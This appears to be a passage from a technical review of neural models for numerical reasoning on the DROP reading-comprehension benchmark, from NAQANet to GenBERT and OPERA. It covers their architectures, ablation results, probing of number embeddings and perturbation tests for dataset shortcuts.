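- 10 − 6, the length of another touchdown pass minus the number of games the Titans had lost that season.

NAQANet's count output provides one more way to get the answer, because the answer is below 10. The model could choose the label "4", as though the question were about the number of field goals.

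The marginal likelihood does not distinguish between these derivations. A model that gives 40 − 36 a probability of 0.6 and the rest zero has a loss of −log 0.6. A model that gives 0.6 to 10 − 6 instead has the same loss, although what it has learned is useless for the next passage. Min and colleagues also point out that training maximizes the sum of the probabilities, but at test time the model outputs only one derivation. The model can therefore spread its probability over several accidental matches and have a low loss, even though its most likely output is a wrong expression.

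Estimates of how common this is depend on which derivations researchers allow. For questions with number answers, Min and colleagues found an average of 8.2 matching equations and a median of 3. Andor and colleagues looked at all types of answer and found two or more derivations for 36 percent of those that had any. The model should still learn the correct derivation because it follows the same pattern each time, while coincidences differ from passage to passage. For example, subtracting a team's losses from the length of a pass might give the right answer once but will rarely do so again.

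Min and colleagues tested how much harm remains. Their alternative, hard EM, keeps the full list of matching derivations but at each step trains only on the one to which the model currently gives the highest probability. They compared it with marginal likelihood on DROP's number questions:

| Model | Exact match, marginal likelihood | Exact match, hard EM |
|---|---|---|
| QANet with arithmetic and counting | 43.8 | 45.0 |
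| BERT with arithmetic | 39.7 | 52.8 |

The QANet version is nearly the same model as NAQANet, and it gained only 1.2 points. Spurious derivations therefore probably explain little of NAQANet's shortfall, at least judging by this remedy. They did much more damage to the BERT version, which used a slightly different set of operations. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) also reports a large effect, in a later model that writes out its derivation as a short program. That model's F1 on number questions was 55.6 with marginal likelihood, 68.7 with hard EM and 70.3 with the paper's own method. This method uses a second network to reconstruct the question from each derivation, and trains on the derivation that makes the question easiest to recover. It would be hard to guess from 10 − 6, for instance, that the question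 was about field goals.

Models trained by these improved methods usually reached correct answers through correct derivations. Min and colleagues checked 50 development questions by hand and found that 92 percent of the correct answers had a correct derivation. Shao and colleagues got the same figure from 50 of their model's correct answers. They also checked 50 harder cases, in which three training methods had all reached the right answer but by different derivations. The hard EM model's derivation was correct in only 10 percent of these, and their own model's in 58 percent. Nobody reported a similar check for NAQANet, whose training did not guard against derivations that reach the right answer by coincidence, so an unknown part of its 47.0 F1 may come from them.

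### What each output added

To see which outputs mattered, Dua and colleagues added each of the three new ones to QANet separately and then all three together.

| Model | Test F1 | Change from QANet |
|---|---|---|
| QANet | 28.4 | |
| With question spans | 28.2 | −0.2 |
| With counting | 32.8 | +4.4 |
| With addition and subtraction | 43.0 | +14.6 |
| Complete NAQANet | 47.0 | +18.7 |

Addition and subtraction brought by far the largest gain, as DROP's mix of questions would suggest. Question spans made no real difference by themselves, perhaps because the options in a question such as "Castile or Barcelona?" usually appear in the passage too, where QANet could already copy them. The gains from the three separate changes add up to 18.8 points, almost exactly the gain of the complete model, so each change seems to have helped mostly with questions that the others could not answer.

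NAQANet's overall lead of 16 points over BERT came entirely from questions whose answers are numbers. On the development questions, it scored 44.2 F1 on numbers, about three times BERT's 14.8. It did worse than BERT on every other answer type, scoring 64.6 against 70.1 on single spans, 35.5 against 42.8 on dates, and 17.1 against 25.0 on answers with several spans.

NAQANet therefore read text less well than BERT but had a better set of outputs. Hu and colleagues combined the two by putting the same kinds of output on the large version of BERT, which raised the development score from 49.2 to 67.4. Most later models designed for DROP kept some form of these outputs. NAQANet remained available through AllenNLP, Ai2's software library, whose documentation describes the model's numerical abilities as "rudimentary". The released copy, AllenNLP's *Numerically Augmented QA Net*, scores 51 F1 on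 the development set, slightly higher than the published one.

### The errors that remained

Dua and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 of NAQANet's wrong answers and noted what kinds of reasoning each question required. Of these questions, 51 percent required arithmetic, 30 percent counting, 23 percent domain knowledge or common sense, and 6 percent working out what a pronoun or description refers to. The categories overlap, and 40 percent of the questions required several kinds of reasoning.

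Arithmetic is common among the errors partly because it is common among the questions. Addition, subtraction and other arithmetic appear in up to 44 percent of the 350 questions that the researchers had labelled earlier. Counting appears in only 16.5 percent of those questions but 30 percent of the errors, a gap too large to attribute to chance even in a sample of 100. The model chose one of ten labels instead of finding and counting the events, which apparently worked poorly.

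One passage gives the populations of ethnic groups in Skopje, and the question asks how many groups had fewer than 10,000 people. Turks (8,595), Bosniaks (7,585) and Vlachs (2,557) qualify, so the answer is 3, but NAQANet answered 2. To count correctly, a model has to compare each figure with 10,000 and keep a tally, and NAQANet's count output does neither explicitly.

Ordinary code did the sums, so the arithmetic errors came from the model choosing the wrong numbers or the wrong signs. In one passage, the Great Turkish War starts in 1683 and lasts 15 years, and the question asks when it ended. The answer is 1698, but NAQANet found both numbers and subtracted instead of adding, which gave 1668. Subtraction is more than twice as common as addition in DROP, so a model that has learned to subtract by default would make this kind of mistake.

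Another question was how many of a commander's 150 men were not sick. The passage reads "Twenty-five of his 150 men were sick", so the answer is 125, but NAQANet answered 145. Most likely, the number-finding software split "Twenty-five" at the hyphen and passed on only "five". If so, the model used the right operation and the right part of the text, and the error occurred before it assigned any signs.

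Letting NAQANet give a wider range of answers would not have helped with some questions. One passage says that a football player called Smith was "sidelined by a torn pectoral muscle" from an injury in practice, and the question asks how many quarters he played. NAQANet answered 2. The correct answer, 0, was one of the ten counts it could output, but choosing it required knowing that a sidelined player does not play.

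## Models designed for DROP, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers raised the best single-model test score on DROP from NAQANet's 47.0 F1 to 87.8. The gains came mainly from stronger pre-trained networks and from outputs that suited DROP's most common questions. Components designed for reasoning about numbers usually added only a few points.

| System | Main new feature | Pre-trained network | Test F1 |
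|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | Counting, addition and subtraction | None | 47.0 |
| NumNet | A graph that compares numbers | None | 68.0 |
| GenBERT | Numbers generated digit by digit | BERT, base version | 72.4 |
| MTMSN | Negation and several spans | BERT, large version | 79.9 |
| BERT with a calculator | Scores for whole calculations | BERT, large version | 80.5 |
| NeRd | Short programs | BERT, large version | 81.7 |
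| TASE | A tag for every word | RoBERTa | 83.6 |
| NumNet+ | NumNet on a pre-trained network | RoBERTa | 84.8 |
| QDGAT | Number types and entities in the graph | RoBERTa | 86.4 |
| OPERA | A set of 11 operations | ALBERT, a later variant of BERT | 87.8 |
| Human score | | | 96.4 |

The pre-trained network strongly affects the ranking. GenBERT is 7.5 points below MTMSN in the table, but MTMSN used a larger network. *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models* (Geva, Gupta and Berant, 2020), which introduced GenBERT, compared the two systems on the base version of BERT. GenBERT scored 72.3 on the development questions and MTMSN 72.8.

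### More types of answer

Hu and colleagues designed MTMSN, the Multi-Type Multi-Span Network, to answer questions that NAQANet could not answer with its four output types. Among other additions, MTMSN handles negation, which is needed for questions such as what percentage of a county's people were not German. For each number in the passage, the model estimates the probability that it needs negating. If the model selects negation as the answer type, it subtracts the number with the highest probability from 100.

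MTMSN also checks whole arithmetic expressions, to avoid the impossible ones that NAQANet could produce by choosing each sign separately. It keeps up to three likely expressions and gives each a second score, based on all its numbers and signs together. It then chooses the expression with the highest product of the two scores.

Hu and colleagues removed each component in turn to measure its effect on the development score, which was 80.5 for the complete model.

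| Component removed | Development F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 58.0 | −22.5 |
| Negation | 70.9 | −9.6 |
| Counting | 75.6 | −4.9 |
| Answers with several spans | 78.4 | −2.1 |
| Second score for expressions | 78.7 | −1.8 |

Andor and colleagues prevented impossible combinations of signs in another way, by having BERT score complete calculations. For two numbers with word vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, a small network f makes a vector for the pair, and each operation has its own learned weights w:

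score(operation, i, j) = w_operation · f(hᵢ, hⱼ, hᵢ ∘ hⱼ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. The softmax function turns the scores of all the candidates, including text spans and the numbers 0 to 9, into probabilities. For the question about Chinese and European nationals in Bangkok, the model gave the highest score to the candidate Diff(55893, 48341), and the calculator returned 7,552. NAQANet's answer of −55,893 was not among the candidates, because a subtraction takes two numbers.

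This model's development score also rose, from 69.9 to 78.8, once it could subtract from 100. Ran, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *NumNet*, got a similar result by including an extra "100" among the numbers in the passage, which raised their improved version of NAQANet from 55.3 to 64.5. Three teams working on different models each gained about nine points from this one operation. The gain was this large because DROP contains many census passages. MTMSN chose negation for 11.5 percent of the development questions and got 96.3 percent of those exactly right.

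MTMSN could still fail when a question containing "not" was about a number of people instead of a percentage. One passage gives Northern Cyprus a population of 256,644, of whom 2,482 were born in the United Kingdom. Asked how many were not born there, the model answered 144,923 instead of 254,162.

### Answers with several spans

For a question with several answers, MTMSN first predicts the number of spans, up to eight, and then takes that many of the highest-scoring spans that do not overlap. *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* (Segal, Efrat and colleagues, 2019) replaced this procedure with TASE (tag-based span extraction), which decides for every word whether it belongs to the answer. In one version, the tag B marks the first word of an answer span, I marks a later word in the span, and O marks a word outside the answer.

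One DROP question asks who received over 50 percent of a county's vote, and the answers are Barack Obama and George W. Bush. The passage mentions Obama twice, with 50.5 percent in 2008 and 48.4 percent in 2012. Only the first mention answers the question, but DROP's reference answer gives just the name. Training therefore adds up the probabilities of all taggings that mark each reference name at least once, much as NAQANet's training did for all derivations that reached an answer.

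With the large version of BERT, TASE exactly matched 53.6 percent of the multi-span answers in the development set, compared with 25.1 percent for MTMSN. Questions with multi-span answers make up less than 5 percent of the set, so the overall effect was small. The method was easy to add to other models, and Segal and colleagues report that all top ten systems on DROP's public ranking in September 2020 used their code. *What's in your Head?* (2021) later added the tagger to GenBERT, which had handled multi-span answers badly.

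TASE is also a useful baseline for judging the more elaborate models. It used the same kind of counting and arithmetic outputs as NAQANet and had no special component for comparing numbers, but its RoBERTa version scored 83.6 on the test questions.

### How NumNet compares numbers

NAQANet treats numbers like other words until its last stage, so it may never learn which of two numbers is larger. In one census passage, 10.1 percent of residents were under 18 and 56.2 percent were between 18 and 24. Ran and colleagues asked their improved version of NAQANet which group was larger and which was smaller, and it answered "under the age of 18" to both questions.

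Ran and colleagues designed NumNet to supply the missing comparisons. It builds a graph in which each number is a node and the edges record which numbers are larger. For example, suppose the invented football report above, with its field goals of 28, 51 and 43 yards, also mentions a 70-yard run. The question is again how many yards longer the longest field goal was than the shortest.

The graph has four nodes: 28, 43, 51 and 70. Ordinary code compares every pair and draws a "greater than" edge from the larger number to the smaller:

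- 70 → 51, 70 → 43 and 70 → 28;
- 51 → 43 and 51 → 28;
- 43 → 28.

A "less than or equal" edge runs the other way between each pair. If the same number appears twice in a passage, each mention gets its own node, because the two may describe different things. Numbers in the question get nodes too, such as the 7 in "How many age groups made up more than 7% of the population?"

Each node starts with the vector the network computed for its number from the surrounding text. The nodes then exchange information in a process called message passing. Each round has three steps.

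The model first gives each node j a relevance weight between 0 and 1, using learned weights w and b:

αⱼ = sigmoid(w · vⱼ + b)

Next, each node i receives a message from its neighbours. The message is an average of their vectors, after the model has multiplied each by its relevance weight and by a matrix W that depends on the type of edge:

mᵢ = (1 / number of neighbours) × Σⱼ αⱼ W_edge vⱼ

"Greater than" and "less than or equal" edges have different matrices, so the message depends on whether a neighbour is larger or smaller. The matrices also depend on whether each number comes from the question or the passage. Finally, the node combines the message with its own vector:

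vᵢ′ = ReLU(W_f vᵢ + mᵢ + b_f)

ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. NumNet's vectors have 128 entries, but the calculation can be followed with just one. Suppose that every node starts with the value 1, the relevance weight is 1 for the field goals and 0 for the run, "greater than" edges multiply by 1, and "less than or equal" edges multiply by 0. Suppose also that W_f is 1 and b_f is 0 in the last step.

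| Node | Message | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | (1 from 43 + 1 from 51 + 0 from 70) / 3 = 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 43 | (0 from 28 + 1 from 51 + 0 from 70) / 3 = 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 51 | (0 from 28 + 0 from 43 + 0 from 70) / 3 = 0 | 1.00 |
| 70 | (0 from 28 + 0 from 43 + 0 from 51) / 3 = 0 | 1.00 |

The values now rank the field goals by length. The longest has the lowest value, and the shortest has the highest because two longer field goals sent it messages. The 70 has the same value as the 51, but in the full model the other entries of its vector can still encode that it describes a run. NumNet's arithmetic output, which works like NAQANet's, can then calculate 51 − 28 = 23.

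Ran and colleagues used three rounds of message passing. Two rounds worked best for comparison questions, while the gains from four or more were unstable. They attributed the instability to over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the nodes' vectors too similar.

### What the graph added, and what it cannot do

NumNet scored 68.0 on the test questions, 21 points above NAQANet, but its graph accounts for only a small part of the difference. The improved NAQANet, which has no graph, scored 64.3. One improvement was recognising decimals, since the original handled only whole numbers. Without this change, the improved model's score on the development questions fell from 64.5 to 51.2.

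A more direct test kept the graph but removed the information about which numbers were larger. This lowered NumNet's development score from 68.0 to 65.2. The score on comparison questions fell further, from 80.4 to 75.9, as expected, since those questions depend on which number is larger. Ran and colleagues had workers rewrite the comparison questions for that measurement because the first option named was the right answer too often.

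NumNet cannot compare numbers that it would first have to calculate. One passage gives the share of a county's population in each five-year age group, and the question asks whether more people were 40 and older or 19 and younger. The listed groups aged 40 and over add up to 51.5 percent:

7.9 + 8.5 + 8.0 + 7.0 + 6.4 + 13.7 = 51.5

The listed groups aged 19 and under add up to 6.3 + 6.7 + 6.5 = 19.5 percent. NumNet answered "19 and younger". The software builds the graph using only numbers that appear in the text, and message passing then changes the nodes' vectors without adding nodes, so there is no node for 51.5 or 19.5. The arithmetic output can add numbers, but only to produce the final answer, so the model cannot compare two sums. Ran and colleagues found that 19 percent of NumNet's errors on sorting and comparison questions involved calculated numbers like these.

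### Adding types and entities

NumNet+ combined the graph with RoBERTa and allowed answers with several spans. It scored 84.8, 1.2 points more than TASE, which used RoBERTa without a graph. The two models differ in other ways, but the small gap suggests that the graph mattered less once the underlying network was stronger.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Question Directed Graph Attention Network for Numerical Reasoning over Text*, kept the graph but changed its edges. Their model, QDGAT, connects numbers of the same type, such as two percentages or two dates. It also connects each number to any entity, such as a person or place, in the same sentence. They tried adding NumNet's "greater than" edges as well, but left them out because early experiments showed no improvement.

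One question asks how many yards the kicker John Kasay kicked in total. The passage mentions his 45-yard field goal near the beginning and his 49-yard one near the end. NumNet+ found only the first and answered 45. QDGAT's graph connects both numbers to Kasay, and the model correctly answered 45 + 49 = 94.

QDGAT also uses a summary of the question to guide each round of message passing. It scored 85.9 on the development set, compared with 84.9 without the types and entities and 85.0 without guidance from the question. On the test set, it scored 86.4. Preparing the data more carefully and training on SQuAD first raised the test score to 87.6, a gain nearly as large as QDGAT's lead over NumNet+.

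### Programs and operations

NeRd, the Neural Symbolic Reader, writes a small program for each question. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Symbolic Reader*, gave it two parts: a "reader", such as BERT, that encodes the passage and question, and a "programmer" that generates the program one symbol at a time. Ordinary code then runs the program. For the question about the longest and shortest field goals, a program of this kind could be:

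DIFF(MAX(28, 51, 43), MIN(28, 51, 43))

The inner operations return 51 and 28, and the outer one subtracts them to get 23. Because one operation can use the result of another, a program can in principle compare two sums, which NumNet cannot do.

Models that generate programs are hard to train on DROP because it contains no programs to learn from. NeRd's creators therefore assembled candidate programs that produce the reference answers. Shao and colleagues, who reused these programs, report that the set covered 93.2 percent of the training questions. NeRd beat earlier models even with only 20 percent of the program annotations. People wrote the programs for a later model, described in *A Neural-Symbolic Approach to Natural Language Understanding* (2022), but the cost limited annotation to 32,011 of the 77,409 training questions.

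*Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019) also turned questions into programs, but built the operations from small neural networks. Its model learned partly from programs and intermediate results produced by simple rules, and beat earlier systems on the part of DROP that its operations covered. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (Saha, Joty and Hoi, 2021) trained this model on all DROP questions with numerical answers. The model got 58.1 percent right with every available form of extra training information, and at most 18.5 percent when any form was missing.

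OPERA avoids complete programs. Zhou, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *OPERA*, defined 11 operations:

- addition and subtraction;
- the maximum and minimum of a set of numbers;
- the item with the highest or lowest value, such as the player with the longest catch;
- the item with the higher or lower value out of two;
- counting;
- finding an item together with its value;
- copying a span.

The model estimates how relevant each operation is to the question. It uses a learned vector for each operation to collect information from the passage, then averages the results, weighted by relevance. This average helps the model choose among outputs like those of NAQANet and TASE. The operation called MAX therefore signals to the network that the question is probably about a maximum, rather than calculating one.

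This signal can help the model choose the right type of answer. One "How many" question requires adding the lengths of three touchdown passes, which were 23, 40 and 10 yards. NumNet+ and QDGAT both treated "How many" as a request to count and answered 0, while OPERA selected addition and answered 73. In a sample of 50 questions, OPERA's first choice of operation was correct for 88 percent.

The operations raised OPERA's overall score only slightly, from 85.7 to 86.5 on the development questions with RoBERTa. Switching from RoBERTa to ALBERT raised the score slightly more, by 1.0 point. An ensemble of seven copies reached 89.1 on the test questions.

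### How GenBERT learned arithmetic

GenBERT can copy a span or generate an answer one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. It has no calculator and no separate outputs for counting or arithmetic, so to answer 23, it generates "2" and then "3". When trained on DROP alone, it had a development score of only 49.3. Geva and colleagues took this as a sign that DROP has too few examples to teach a model arithmetic, so they created millions of extra examples automatically.

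They first changed how the model represents numbers. BERT normally breaks text into word pieces. A common number may be a single piece, but a less common one breaks into irregular chunks, so 17484 might become "174" and "84". These chunks make it hard to learn place value, the rule that a digit's position determines its value. Digit tokenization instead splits every number into single digits, here 1, 7, 4, 8 and 4. A version of GenBERT without digit tokenization failed to learn the numerical exercises at all.

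The second change, random shift, compensates for the shortness of the exercises. BERT gives each piece of its input a position number, up to 512. An exercise such as "1086.1 − 2.54 + 343.8" uses only the first few positions, so a model could learn to calculate only there. In a DROP passage, the numbers may be hundreds of positions further on. During training, the researchers therefore added the same random amount to every position number in a short input. In one comparison, this raised the DROP score from 65.4 to 67.2.

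The numerical exercises came from six templates, which the researchers filled with random numbers, dates and dictionary words to make a million examples.

| Template | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting up to four numbers | 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21 | −26025.14 |
| Largest, smallest or average | largest(13.42, 115.5, 72.76) | 115.5 |
| Word with the largest or smallest number | arg min(highish 137.1, sightliness 43.2) | sightliness |
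| Earliest or latest date | oldest(June 04, 959; 01 May 959) | 01 May 959 |
| Time between two dates | diff in days(05 April 112; June 01, 112) | 57 |
| Percentages | percent not sunbird: sunbird 33.2%, defector 60.77%, molehill 6.03% | 66.8 |

Another 2.5 million examples were short generated stories with questions. Geva and colleagues took 12 sentence patterns from school maths problems and filled them from a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words. A program kept track of who had how many of each thing, so it could work out the answers. In one story, a commander recruits 1,949 Polish families in Spain, a householder recruits 1,996 Japanese families there, and there are also 77 Chinese families. One question asks how many more Japanese than Polish families there were, and the answer is 47. Another asks how many of the families in Spain were not Polish:

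1,996 + 77 = 2,073

GenBERT learned to answer more than 96 percent of both kinds of example correctly. The researchers then trained it on DROP.

| Extra training before DROP | Development F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 49.3 |
| Stories | 67.8 |
| Numerical exercises | 68.2 |
| Both | 72.3 |

Most of the improvement was on questions with numerical answers, where F1 rose from 42.3 to 75.2. Geva and colleagues also trained the model on BERT's original task, predicting hidden words, so that it would not lose its ability to handle ordinary language. After training, the model scored 88.6 F1 on SQuAD, the same as BERT.

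### Calculators or generated answers

GenBERT sometimes made arithmetic mistakes that a calculator would not make. For one question, it generated 110,100 instead of 1,130,100, leaving out a digit. Such inexact answers, together with spans that were too long or too short, made up 23 of the 100 errors that Geva and colleagues examined.

They argued that calculators were too inflexible. The models of the time allowed only small counts and short sums, and longer ones would have made the search for derivations much harder. A calculator that runs as the last step also cannot help when the sum is an intermediate step. For example, to answer "Who threw 45 total yards for touchdowns?", a model has to add up each player's yards and then find the player whose total is 45.

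Results on questions with a single-span answer give this argument some support. GenBERT scored 74.5 on them, against 71.3 for MTMSN on the same version of BERT, and Geva and colleagues suggest that calculating inside the network probably helped. But GenBERT's extra training also included a large amount of Wikipedia text, which could have improved its reading in general.

Calculators were also easier to extend than the argument implies. Andor and colleagues tested their model on 562 school maths problems, about half of which need multiplication or division. It answered 48.6 percent correctly without those operations and 74.0 percent with them. Also training it on DROP, which used neither operation, raised the score to 83.2 percent. Adding each operation required only a new set of weights and a few hundred training problems.

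Adding a skill to GenBERT required new training examples but no new design. In the sample of 100 errors, 43 were on questions that required skills the generated data did not cover, such as sorting, or that were not numerical. Geva and colleagues also tested both kinds of model on three other sets of addition and subtraction problems, where GenBERT answered 22 to 28 percent correctly and MTMSN 28 to 33 percent. All the models failed completely on problems with more than three numbers.

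On DROP itself, the two approaches were about equal for models of the same size. GenBERT scored 75.2 on numerical answers and MTMSN scored 75.0. A model could evidently learn the arithmetic DROP required from several million examples, but this was little more accurate than using a calculator.

### Training data made to resemble DROP

In *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning over Text*, Saha, Joty and Hoi (2022) object that GenBERT's extra data was designed to share DROP's vocabulary, question patterns and range of numbers. If so, the rise from 49.3 to 72.3 may partly reflect training on questions much like those in the test.

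Geva and colleagues' description supports much of this. They chose the six numerical templates to suit DROP, and one gives practice on the same "percent not" questions that were worth nine points to other models. The stories used one vocabulary about history and another about the NFL, DROP's two most productive subjects. The Wikipedia text came from pages with words such as "season", "demographics" or "battle" in their titles, and they discarded many paragraphs with fewer than 15 numbers.

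The objection does not explain the whole improvement. On the three sets of school maths problems, GenBERT got at most 2 percent right before the extra training and at least 22 percent afterwards. The stories used sentence patterns from the source of one of these sets, but training on the numerical exercises alone produced the same score on that set, 22.8 percent. GenBERT therefore learned some arithmetic that it could use outside DROP, although it still got most of the problems wrong.

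The models with calculators were tailored to DROP as well. They had a special operation for subtracting from 100, and QDGAT had a number type for yards, which it recognised with hand-written rules. OPERA learned its operations partly from question patterns such as "how many yards … longest".

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested such models on other material, using "how many" questions they collected from English exams for Chinese school students. Without further training, NumNet+ answered 39.3 percent correctly and QDGAT 43.7 percent, about half their scores on DROP. OPERA scored a few points higher than both in a similar test. Chen, Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the lack of training on exam questions.

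## Tests of whether high scores meant reasoning

A model can score well on DROP without reasoning if it finds shortcuts. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a statistical pattern in the data that lets a model do well without gaining all the knowledge the task requires. Researchers looked for shortcuts with perturbations, controlled changes to a question or passage that show whether a model's answer changes as it should. They found that NAQANet hardly used the passage to answer questions that offer two options, such as which of two groups is larger. Later models relied on the passage more, but small changes in meaning still led them to wrong answers.

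### NAQANet's score on comparisons

The first results were encouraging. Wallace and colleagues selected the questions in DROP's development set that NAQANet should be able to answer only if it encodes the sizes of numbers. They left out questions on addition, subtraction and counting, which NAQANet can answer without this information.

| Type of question | Example | Questions | NAQANet's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
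| Either-or comparison | Which country is a bigger exporter, Brazil or Uruguay? | 477 | 89.0 |
| Other comparison | Which player had a touchdown longer than 20 yards? | 227 | 49.8 |
| Superlative, number answer | How many yards was the shortest field goal? | 475 | 69.2 |
| Superlative, span answer | Who kicked the longest field goal? | 380 | 66.3 |
| All development questions | | 9,536 | 49.2 |

Choosing at random between two options would score about 50, so a score of 89.0 looked like strong evidence of numeracy. NAQANet has no component that compares numbers, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that it had learned to compare them during its training on reading comprehension.

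### What word vectors record about size

If NAQANet can compare numbers, the vectors that represent them must contain information about their size. Wallace and colleagues tested this with probes, small networks trained to extract one kind of information from another model's vectors. They kept the vectors fixed, trained each probe on 80 percent of the whole numbers in a range, and tested it on the other 20 percent. A probe that works on numbers it has never seen must be using information in the vectors.

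They set three tasks:

- **List maximum.** The probe receives the vectors of five numbers of similar size and picks the largest. Guessing gives 20 percent.
- **Decoding.** The probe receives one vector and outputs the number's value, so the vector for "71" should produce 71.0.
- **Addition.** The probe receives two vectors and outputs the sum of the two numbers.

For decoding and addition, the researchers measured the root mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss:

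RMSE = √(average of (output − correct value)²)

| Vectors | List maximum, 0 to 99 | List maximum, 0 to 9,999 | Decoding error, 0 to 999 | Addition error, 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16% | 21% | 292.9 | 410.3 |
| GloVe (one vector per word) | 90% | 72% | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| BERT (word pieces) | 95% | 52% | 29.0 | 67.8 |
| ELMo (characters) | 98% | 76% | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Character network, untrained | 97% | 84% | 9.7 | 14.4 |
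| Character network, trained on the task | 97% | 88% | 4.9 | 7.8 |

All the pre-trained vectors contained information about the size of numbers. BERT's vectors did well on small numbers but were the worst of the pre-trained vectors on large ones, probably because BERT splits numbers into word pieces irregularly. Two neighbouring numbers, such as 1234 and 1235, may have no piece in common, while a network that reads characters receives them as almost the same sequence. GenBERT avoids this problem by splitting numbers into digits, which *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions (Full Thesis)* (2024) also found was important for a high DROP score.

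Character networks have a similar weakness if digits with the same place value do not line up. Software often pads short words with blank characters on the right, so the first digit of 11, which stands for ten, is in the same position as the first digit of 110, which stands for a hundred. Wallace and colleagues found that padding on the left instead greatly reduced errors.

The untrained character network is a reason for caution about all these results. Its weights were random, so it had learned nothing about numbers, yet the probe picked the maximum of large numbers 84 percent of the time. The network's vectors preserved enough of each number's spelling for the probe to learn how to compare them. A successful probe therefore shows that a model could work out a number's size from its vectors, but not that NAQANet does so when it answers a question.

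### Larger numbers

Wallace and colleagues tested NAQANet by changing the numbers in DROP's development passages. For each passage, they added the same random whole number to every number in the text, or multiplied every number by it, which kept the numbers in the same order. For example, multiplying by 20 turns field goals of 28, 51 and 43 yards into 560, 1,020 and 860 yards, and the second is still the longest. They changed only the vectors that the network received and kept the original text, so the reference answer stayed correct as long as the model selected the same place in the passage.

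| Change to the passage | F1, all questions | F1, superlatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 67.7 |
| Add 1 to 20 | 47.7 | 64.1 |
| Add 21 to 100 | 41.4 | 40.4 |
| Multiply by 2 to 10 | 41.1 | 39.3 |
| Multiply by 11 to 100 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| Write numbers from 0 to 20 as words | 45.5 | 63.8 |
| Write numbers from 21 to 100 as words | 41.9 | 46.1 |

The largest change cut the score on superlative questions by more than half, a drop of 35.7 points. A general method of finding the largest number in a list would not be affected, so NAQANet had apparently learned the order of the numbers common in its training data. Overall scores fell less because most DROP questions do not require knowing which number is larger.

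The model might also have failed to recognise 1,020 yards as the length of a kick because no field goal can be that long, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since the probes failed in the same way on bare lists of numbers. After training on numbers from 0 to 150, the list-maximum probe picked the largest of five numbers between 151 and 200 only 14 percent of the time with BERT's vectors and 21 percent with GloVe's, no better than guessing. A character network trained on the task reached 82 percent.

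Wallace and colleagues made NAQANet's training data more varied by adding a second copy of each comparison and superlative question with altered numbers in the passage. This roughly doubled the model's F1 on superlative questions about passages with even larger numbers. The model could evidently learn about larger numbers but had little practice with them in DROP.

### Questions with their words shuffled

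Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, tested whether NAQANet and five later models understood the questions, using the 6,848 development questions that either had a number as the answer or asked for a comparison. In one test, they shuffled the words of each question and left the passage unchanged. For example, a question asking how many years a population took to fall from 10,000 to about 1,100 became one that begins "10000 for from years to decrease it population". In a milder version, they shuffled blocks of three words. In another test, they gave the models only the beginning of each question.

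| Model | F1, original question | F1, three-word blocks shuffled | F1, every word shuffled | F1, first five words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 45.7 | 41.9 | 37.2 | 19.5 |
| MTMSN | 78.0 | 72.9 | 50.0 | 22.8 |
| NeRd | 79.0 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 25.7 |
| GenBERT | 73.3 | 69.0 | 55.8 | 19.2 |
| TASE | 79.2 | 71.8 | 34.4 | 23.9 |
| NumNet+ | 79.8 | 73.8 | 45.6 | 22.5 |

The models still scored between 34 and 61 when every word was out of order. Al-Negheimish and colleagues had expected scores close to chance, which is very low here. Subtracting two random numbers from the passage gives the right answer 1.8 percent of the time. They took the results as a sign that the models were not reasoning about the question.

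That conclusion is too strong, because many shuffled questions are still understandable. The words "years", "population", "decrease", "10000" and "1100" suggest only one sensible question, and a person could answer it from the passage. The order of the two populations doesn't matter, since the number of years between them is the same either way. A correct answer to such a question may show only that the word order was redundant.

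Word order matters more in a question such as "How many yards longer was Smith's first touchdown than Jones's second?" Once the words are shuffled, nobody can tell whether "first" refers to Smith's touchdown or Jones's. A model that still answered such shuffled questions correctly would be using something other than their meaning. But Al-Negheimish and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of question or ask people to answer the shuffled ones, so it is unclear what a careful reader would score on them.

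More recent work on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, supports this objection. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on two benchmarks after deleting or shuffling words: MNLI, which has known shortcuts, and ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models. After shuffling, the four open-weight models kept 32 to 52 percent of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but at most 27 percent on any part of ANLI. The same model could therefore appear insensitive to word order on MNLI but not on ANLI.

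When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also removed all the nouns, every system that answered directly kept 36 to 72 percent of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. The one model that reasoned before answering kept similar shares on both, though it was tested on only 400 items per task. The general pattern also appeared on 368 newly written items, so memorised test questions do not seem to explain it. They conclude that such tests reveal more about the benchmark than about the model. They did not test DROP, but by the same argument, NeRd's 61 F1 may mostly reflect how many DROP questions can be worked out from their keywords.

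### Guessing from the first few words

The shortened questions are better evidence of guessing, because they leave out information that a reader needs. The full questions average 12 words. The first five words of the population question are "How many years did it", which mention neither the population nor either figure. The models still scored 19 to 26 F1 with five words, 11 to 15 with three and 4 to 9 with two.

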